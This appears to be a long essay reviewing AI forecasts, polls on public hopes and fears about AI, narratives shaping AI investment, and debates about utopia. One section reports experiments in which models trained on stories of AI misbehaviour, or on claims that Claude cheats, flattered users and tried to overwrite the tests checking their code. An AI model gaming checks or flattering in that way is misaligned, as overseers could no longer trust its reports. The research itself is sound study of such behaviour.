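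In July, a preliminary update raised the estimated pace to about 75%. By August the team put it at 70 to 90%. Its three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. One of them thought there was a 10% chance that this would not happen until after October 2070.

The team grades its own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but it also publishes its mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported, for example, that a graph they had released with the scenario contained an error. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path of the model they had meant to show.

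### Five months ahead

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the team's most aggressive model.

This is consistent with the earlier grades. A hiker can be behind schedule and still be walking faster than the schedule requires. The 75% compares AI's progress so far with the progress predicted in the story, while the 1.7 measures how much AI is now adding to the speed of progress.

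The estimate comes from a METR report published on 5 November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they relied mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

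To see where a figure like 1.7 might come from, take 80% of the extra speed:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The result depends heavily on how one analyzes the data. METR's alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The same calculation then gives:

| Estimate of the current pace, compared with the past | Speed-up due to AI, if AI explains 80% of the gain |
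|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 |

A value of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing unusual is happening, while 2.9 would mean that AI already accounts for most of the speed of AI research at Anthropic. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the historical pace. It also said that its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

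Outsiders can't easily check which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up its competitors. That is a sensible reason, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

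*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in and was about to sell shares to the public. A company about to do that might want investors to hear that it is improving quickly. But METR takes no payment for its work, and it has criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

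### How far should one report move a forecast?

After METR's report, all the *AI 2027* forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Before the report, the most confident forecaster, Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

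The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws much the same conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He also lists ways this could fail to happen, including bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet.

Changing one's mind this quickly can be a sign of honesty, and the forecasters named the evidence that had moved them and admitted that their model had been wrong. But a surprising measurement can also be wrong. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 4% chance, the odds against it are 24 to 1. A report that the event has happened raises that chance to 50% only if such a report is 24 times as likely when the event has happened as when it hasn't. A report with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 may not be that strong.

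The team had other reasons for the change, though. It had never fully trusted its model, and several simpler methods also pointed to 2027 or 2028. One extrapolates what Anthropic's employees say about how much AI helps them, and the team acknowledged that such reports may be too optimistic. The team published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 will be easy to check by the end of that year.

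### Too early, then too late

Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everybody had underestimated its pace, superforecasters and the public most of all. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Todd thinks that when they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five is a tiny sample, and the site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts a prediction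 that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would count it as nearly right.

Distrusting detailed stories about the future would have kept a reader from believing Musk's date. The same caution probably contributed to the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast. They do well in politics partly by assuming that next year will look much like this one, and AI has been changing too fast for that assumption to work.

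Todd gives a more specific explanation for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same amount of progress later might take a score from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Neither mistake has much to do with stories about the future. A forecaster who distrusted every scenario and simply extended the latest trends would have done better than most experts.

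This partly supports Kurzweil, who made his forecasts by extrapolating trends. His prediction that AI would be able to do everything a human can by 2029 once looked extreme, but some serious forecasters now predict an earlier date for AI that can automate all white-collar work.

But all of these recent misses come from a single run of fast progress. If progress had stalled in 2024, the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic, and the lesson would have been to be more cautious. Doubling every estimate because the last few were too low could therefore be a mistake too. Most forecasters, including Todd, were too cautious about capability, but they were right to be cautious about the economy, since they correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

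### Forecasts nobody has scored

The scored forecasts are all about what AI can do, how fast it improves or how much money it makes, not about whether the Singularity will turn out well or badly. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everybody and one in which people keep control of it. Even if reality had matched the scenario's pace exactly, that would not show which ending was more likely.

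Silver's scale has the same limitation, because it measures the size of a change and not whether the change is good. The rise of humans gets the top score, even though it was a disaster for many other species.

When LEAP asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and a "somewhat positive" effect is far from utopia. About two thirds of both the experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Nobody can score these forecasts of AI's overall effect before 2046, and even then people may disagree about what counts as positive.

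Accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities don't settle the argument about its dangers either. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either side's mind. The specialists' forecasts about the Olympiad then proved more accurate than the superforecasters'. That is a reason to take the specialists' views on AI progress more seriously, but they could still be wrong about what very capable AI will do.

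Some narrower questions about harm and benefit will have answers sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that LEAP asked about major risks in May and June 2026, including the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, and planned to ask about benefits next. Kurzweil made one of the few predictions about how people would live that have been graded so far. He wrote that there would still be a human underclass in 2019, and the volunteers rated this the most accurate of the 105 statements.

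## What do hopeful and fearful stories do to the public and to AI development?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of how the Singularity will turn out, so people form their expectations partly from stories. Films, novels, news reports and company essays describe how intelligent machines will help or harm people. These stories might change what the public fears, what investors fund and even how AI systems behave. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but the case for others is mainly argument.

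### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) looked for common themes in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction, and they describe four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that humans will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will turn against them.

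Whether a hope turns into its matching fear depends on who has control. Dihal explains in a lecture description that the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfill people's hopes would also let it refuse. A robot servant clever enough to guess what its owner wants could also guess when its owner plans to switch it off. Good's condition that the machine be docile rests on the same concern. This condition matters less for AI that people use as a tool, for example to develop a drug, because the drug's effects don't depend on the machine's choices.

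Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, tested these ideas in a UK survey of 1,078 people, some years before ChatGPT came out. Those who had heard of AI rated eight statements on scales from 1 to 10. In this table, scores of 8 to 10 count as "excited" or "likely", and scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned":

| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 29% | 13% | 48% |
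| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Immortality (hope) | Improve medicine so much that people could live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 8% | 51% | 18% |
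| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Become more powerful than people | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only two of the four hopes excited more people than they worried. The hope of a perfect friend worried almost three times as many people as it excited, although the statement describing it included nothing bad. Cave and colleagues think people saw the unpleasant side of the idea for themselves.

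Few of these people had utopian expectations. They thought the most likely good outcome was that computers would do more chores, and only 19% thought it likely that AI would let people live forever. But the statements differ in how extreme they are, so the survey can't show that people would rather have an easier life than a longer one.

It also doesn't show that fiction caused the fears, since someone can worry about losing a job to a machine without getting the idea from a story. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction.

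### The public and the experts

Americans who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than other Americans. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report two surveys that the Pew Research Center carried out in 2024, one of 5,410 adults and one of 1,013 experts:

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
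| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts had written or presented papers at AI conferences. They know more about the technology, but optimists are also more likely to enter the field, so the gap alone doesn't show which group is right. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men expecting a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women.

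The public has not become more hopeful since then, although many more people now use AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, only 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 48% expecting a negative effect.

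According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40% after two lower years. Worry about jobs has grown faster. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025.

People worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In Pew's 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to harm society, while 31% expected it to affect them personally for the worse. This could be because people learn about AI's dangers from the news and about its benefits from using it, but the survey didn't test that.

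Survey results also depend on who takes part and which answers they can choose from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, far more than in either Pew survey. Pew let people answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, and 31% did so in 2026. People who agree to make regular forecasts about AI may also like it more than most people do.

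### Do half of Americans expect doom?

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "destroy humanity". Android Central reports that 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change.

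Since 60% and 53% add up to 113%, at least 13% of the people surveyed must have thought that AI would probably do both. The two expectations are compatible, because a machine could help cure cancer in 2035 and turn against people in 2050. So one can't divide the public neatly into people who expect paradise and people who expect ruin.

The 53% is also hard to interpret. The statement gave no date, and "somewhat likely" could mean a 20% chance to one person and a 60% chance to another. In a different survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. That figure is lower, even though anyone who thinks AI will probably end the human race should think it at least as probable that some technology will.

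The questions also differed in that one asked what was likely and the other asked what concerned people. "Destroy humanity" may also suggest something short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilization. A commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* suggests that people may call themselves "very concerned" about extinction just to say it would be very bad. If so, even 41% is too high an estimate of how many people expect it. Another American study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that most people disagreed with statements predicting doom.

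The polls suggest that many Americans regard an AI catastrophe as a real possibility, but they don't show that half of Americans have considered the evidence and put the chance above 50%.

### Why do so few people act on the fear?

Most voters probably don't firmly expect AI to kill them, or the issue would dominate elections. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when about 10,000 people in five countries were surveyed in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. It also found that few people searched the web for "AI extinction", even after prominent researchers and executives signed a public warning about it in 2023.

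They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about death, so they dismiss messages that remind them of it. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. People also pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives, which is difficult with superintelligence because nobody has encountered it.

The explanation about death has the weakest evidence. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. When 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory in a project called Many Labs 4, they did not find the expected effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public. They answer that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible,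 but it suggests that people will face the thought of mass death if they can picture it, so the lack of personal experience may explain most of the indifference.

The main reason doesn't seem to be that people think superhuman AI is far off. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 49% of Americans expected it within five years.

A simpler explanation is that people don't know what they could do. In the UK survey, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One person asked, "Who is going to ask me?" In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them helpful, so most users would lose something useful by giving them up, and one person's refusal would have almost no effect on the danger. So someone can fear AI and use it every day without being inconsistent, much as people who worry about climate change still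 drive to work.

People do sometimes act when they have a definite target. Euronews (2026) reports that a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, called "QuitGPT", surged in popularity after OpenAI agreed in February to let the US military use its AI. The boycotters objected to one company's contract and had an obvious way to protest by leaving that company, but people can't boycott superintelligence before it exists.

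### Experiments that change the story

Polls can show that people have heard a story and are afraid, but not that the story made them afraid. To test that, researchers have to give different stories to otherwise similar people.

Critics such as Gebru and Torres argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

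The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did. This is good evidence that fearing one thing more doesn't make people fear another less. It doesn't fully answer the critics, though, because they are also concerned about governments and funders. A parliament has limited time, and a grant for research on extinction uses money that could have funded research on bias. Reading a few headlines once is also very different from hearing the same warning for ten years.

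Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages people said would most move them to act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 Americans. Each time, people chose the message most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst.

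This method measures only relative appeal, so one theme has to finish last even if all six are effective. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one can distort the result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that one unpopular message about an AI therapist had pulled down the whole mental health theme. They also didn't check whether anybody went on to sign a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, not as a reason for political action. Even the most popular message might therefore not lead many people to act.

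Chatbots could become another source of hopeful stories. A 2026 study found that they gave more hopeful answers about human-level AI than people did. About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, so this could make the public more optimistic over time. But the difference doesn't show that chatbots are persuading anyone, and the closest evidence suggests that a short encounter has only a small effect. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that trying a chatbot changed people's immediate attitudes but not their hope about what AI could do for society.

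### How a promise attracts money

Stories about AI may have more influence on the people who pay for it than on the public. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how beliefs about a future technology affect what people do now. Suppose a company says it can build superintelligence within five years. Investors who believe this give it money, which it uses to hire engineers and buy chips. Competitors don't want to be left behind, so they make similar promises and raise money too. Chipmakers then build factories to meet the demand, and students train for jobs in the industry. By then, many people's savings and careers depend on the promise, whether or not it was well founded when the company made it.

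Disappointment with AI can also reduce its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had not delivered the promised results, and the government soon ended its support for most British AI research.

A larger vision can guide a whole country or industry, because governments and companies plan around it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and society, coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a widely shared and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes earlier research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they wanted different things from it. The earlier researchers warned of a "lock-in" effect, in which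 investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that three competing stories about AI each narrow the choices governments consider. They compared MIRI's warning of extinction, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on the harm AI does to marginalized people now. In their view, all three stories treat the future of AI as fixed in advance.

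Oldenburg and Papyshev's own evidence doesn't fully support this. MIRI wants governments to agree on a way to halt AI development, which would make no sense if nobody could stop it. The Distributed AI Research Institute says that communities can refuse harmful systems. Both groups are trying to change the future, even if they are confident about what will happen otherwise. Oldenburg and Papyshev also analyzed only what the texts say, not whether any government changed its policy because of them.

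### Essays that make AI seem inevitable

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examines two company essays from autumn 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's *The Intelligence Age*. The essays differ greatly in length and tone, but Barkett argues that both make human-level AI seem inevitable and the companies building it seem indispensable.

Altman describes history as moving from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and then the Intelligence Age. Like Kurzweil's numbered epochs, this makes a series of business decisions look like the next stage of history. Altman sums up decades of competing research as "deep learning worked". Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett thinks this criticism makes Amodei's own prophecy more convincing. Neither Altman's essay nor Amodei's discusses investors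 or competitors, and both use "we" in a way that can mean humanity or the author's company.

Barkett is right that a list of past ages is not an argument for the next one. Barkett's criticism of Amodei is less fair. Barkett says that Amodei's admissions of uncertainty do nothing to narrow his claims, but Amodei expects a century of medical progress to take 5 to 10 years rather than one because of the bottlenecks he lists. He also hedges his claim that humanity was already heading toward democracy and the rule of law, calling this at least "a statistical tendency" and not necessarily inevitable.

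Two essays aren't enough to show that the companies' position explains the style. Barkett would need to compare them with essays by people who have nothing to sell, some of whom might also list the ages of history and call the future bright. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't establish whether audiences believed the two essays.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why a vague and distant promise might be especially good at raising money. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some unspecified time, so nobody can say it has failed and investors can keep funding it. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much money such promises raise.

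Part of this criticism is now out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that artificial general intelligence was not clearly technically feasible, but AI has since met several forecasts of its abilities years early. Promises about capability can therefore be checked, but the promise that these abilities will transform civilization for the better is still as hard to check as Belsunces Gonçalves says.

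Company leaders benefit if investors believe that superintelligence is coming, but the belief may still be true. This motive is a reason to give Altman's opinion less weight, but not to ignore test results. The critics have shown that readers should not believe in superintelligence just because an essay makes it sound inevitable, but whether it will arrive remains an open question.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

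A forecast about people can help bring about what it predicts, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. The comparison with the weather is therefore imperfect, because a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains.

Moore's law is partly a self-fulfilling prediction. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the doubling time to two years. By the 1990s, chip companies were publishing shared roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to achieve to keep up. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to meet it too, and its suppliers could plan the right machines years in advance. Some of the regularity in Kurzweil's curves may therefore come from people trying to stay on them. But the prediction could not have come true if physics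 had not allowed smaller transistors.

A self-defeating forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that without further action, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. Governments sent money, doctors and soldiers, and local people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The whole West African epidemic had about 28,600 reported cases in total.

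That forecast was not a failure, since it described what could happen without further action. But the response may not explain the whole difference between the forecast and the outcome. The epidemic had begun to slow in some places before most of the foreign help arrived, and the model may have been too pessimistic. As with the year 2000 bug, people may never agree whether precautions against AI prevented a catastrophe or were unnecessary.

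Expecting AI to become very capable can help make it so, because the expectation attracts investment that pays for chips and engineers. But a confident utopian forecast could make a good outcome less likely, because investors and governments that take one for granted have less reason to fund safety research or plan for people who lose their jobs. Hope can also encourage people to do the work that a good outcome requires, but only if they believe the outcome depends on them.

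Warnings can backfire too. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anybody else to speed up the creation of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one man's opinion, and he may have said it partly for the irony. But anyone who warns that a technology could give its owner power over the whole world also tells ambitious people that it is worth having.

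### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI can also affect AI systems directly. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes novels about rebellious robots, forum posts about how an AI might take over, and essays by company leaders. Developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant. If most of what it has learned about AI assistants comes from stories in which they betray people, it might behave more like the machines in those stories.

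Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the text used to train several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models that received extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made harmful choices more often in tests. Extra documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

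This was a controlled experiment, so it is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a model's behavior and the plot of a film. But the models were far smaller than the ones most people use, and choosing an answer in a test is not the same as carrying out a plan.

An Anthropic experiment also found that a description of cheating can change a model's behavior, even without examples to copy. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a high score. The models became more likely to flatter users and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further training of the kind that companies normally use removed the most serious behavior.

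Governments and researchers need to read warnings about dangerous AI, so ending their publication would be a serious loss. Developers can instead limit the warnings' effect on models by choosing the training data. They can leave some documents out or add others to outweigh them. But if they leave out everything about how AI systems misbehave, the model would be less useful to people trying to prevent that misbehavior.

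Training AI on better stories has shown some promise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that training older versions of Claude on stories about AI systems behaving well reduced misbehavior. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also reduced it. The stories could have this effect without anyone believing they were accurate forecasts.

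Kutasov and colleagues report that their largest improvement came from teaching a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its results on separate audits. A model can apparently learn to behave well in one kind of story without behaving better in others.

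## Would people want the future they are promised?

Even if the optimists are right that superintelligence will arrive, have aims that suit people and do nearly all the work, the people living in that world might not want it. Most surveys miss this possibility because they ask only whether people expect AI to help or harm them. Ruxandra Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a November poll of about 2,000 American adults by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. The poll asked about futures that, in Teslo's view, AI companies would count as success.

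### A vote against success

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

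Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right". She points out that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of extinction above 10%, so people are running that risk for a reward most of them don't want.

Her argument is a serious problem for anyone who defends the risk by pointing to the reward, but the poll covers only part of that reward. Dario Amodei's hopes are mainly for medicine, and a person can reject a world without work and still want the cure for cancer that might come with it. The answers also suggest that many people object more to superintelligence being in charge than to its existence. 59% reject a world that it runs and 45% want it not to exist, so at least 14% object to its rule without wanting it not to exist.

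With 2,000 people, chance alone would move these figures by only about two percentage points. The wording could move them much more. "A world without work" might make one person think of a long retirement and another of unemployment. Most people look forward to retiring, but they expect a pension and feel they have earned it.

A larger Blue Rose survey suggests that money isn't people's only objection. Bharat Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the firm asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups most likely to think it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests, fewer than 30% thought so. People generally preferred a government-guaranteed job to a guaranteed income without a job. They also wanted to share the gains, and when asked who should own the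 robots, they most often chose every citizen equally.

### Do other pollsters find the same?

ITIF, a think tank that favors rapid innovation, accused Blue Rose Research of asking leading questions in an earlier report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected that the survey made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. The Blue Rose report's last slide was about which messages increase support for Democrats.

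ITIF also complained that the report emphasized the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and played down a near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. These results are compatible, because someone can like the AI they expect to use and still dread a far more capable one. The 69% figure is more relevant to judging a utopia that depends on superintelligence.

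Flaws in the earlier survey are a good reason to check other polls, though they don't show that the November questions were slanted. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with differently worded questions and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which fits well with the 68% who want humans to make all major decisions. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) gives some support to the finding about work, reporting that Americans fear AI will take much of the meaning out of work.

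The button result is the least secure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who want it slowed may well press a button that stops it if they are offered no other option.

People also give opinions on things they have never thought about. In 1978, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a position on it. Nobody has lived in a world run by superintelligence, so some answers in the Blue Rose poll are probably no firmer than those residents' opinions.

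A poll like this can show whether people now agree to a future that others are building for them, but not whether they would be unhappy living in it. Their agreement still matters. If a city forces a family out of its home, the family has reason to complain even if it comes to like the new one.

### Why utopias sound unpleasant

People might reject a good world because of how it is described. In his 2021 essay *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that utopias tend to sound dull because a world without serious problems has no conflict to make it interesting. He thinks they also sound uniform, because a writer describes one way of life and readers want many, and alien, because a stranger's ideal world leaves out much of what people love about their own lives, such as their friends and the street they live on.

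George Orwell made a similar point in 1943. He thought the Cratchit family's Christmas dinner in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* was convincing because Christmas comes only once a year. Writers who tried to describe permanent happiness had failed, he argued, because people mostly imagine happiness as relief from something.

None of this shows that a utopia would be bad to live in. Around 1800, about three quarters of American workers farmed, and most of them would probably have been alarmed to hear of a country where almost nobody did. Their descendants left farming gradually, and few want to go back. Like that description of a country with almost no farmers, "a world without work" describes the loss of something familiar without describing what would replace it.

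But the people who left the farms found other work that somebody needed them to do. If machines can do everything better, there may be no such work.

### Purpose in a solved world

Nick Bostrom considers this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that technology is about as advanced as it can get and that people have avoided its dangers and govern themselves well, then asks what they would do all day.

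The usual answer is that people who no longer had to work would have hobbies, play sports and raise children. Bostrom thinks this underestimates the difficulty, because technology would also remove many of the reasons for doing these things. People exercise partly to stay fit, but a drug could keep them fit. They study French to be able to speak it, but a machine might one day write the language directly into their brains. A robot might even be better than a parent at soothing a baby. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", and the loss of practical reasons for nearly all effort "deep redundancy".

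Bostrom offers several replies. One is pleasure, since a civilization that could redesign brains could make boredom impossible. He admits that this isn't enough for everybody, because feeling bored is different from having a boring life. A man altered to delight in counting blades of grass would never feel bored, but few people would want to be him. So Bostrom adds experiences that are valuable because of their content, such as beauty and understanding, and activities people do for their own sake.

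People could also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against this because it makes the game possible. Accepting the rule gives her a real reason to practice her swing. Finally, some purposes survive because other people care who does something. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a robot could not replace him even if it clapped better.

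These replies are fairly convincing about leisure and family, but they may not satisfy the people in Ramamurti's survey who wanted a guaranteed job. Golf works because golfers already know that getting the ball into the hole serves no practical purpose. A job the government invented to make someone feel useful might stop having that effect once the person realized a machine could do it better. Caring for other people is a more promising source of jobs, as long as those who receive the care prefer a human.

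### A small island

Even a world that everybody in it enjoyed might be much worse than it could have been. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that most futures without a catastrophe would be like this. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI.) MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the best futures to a small, distant island that a ship is unlikely to reach unless somebody steers for it.

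They measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the "best feasible" future is 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, rather than the best one imaginable. A eutopia has a value of at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5.

These numbers are defined by comparing a world with a gamble that leads either to the best feasible future or to extinction. A world has a value of 0.7 if getting it for certain seems as good as taking the gamble with a 70% chance of the best feasible future.

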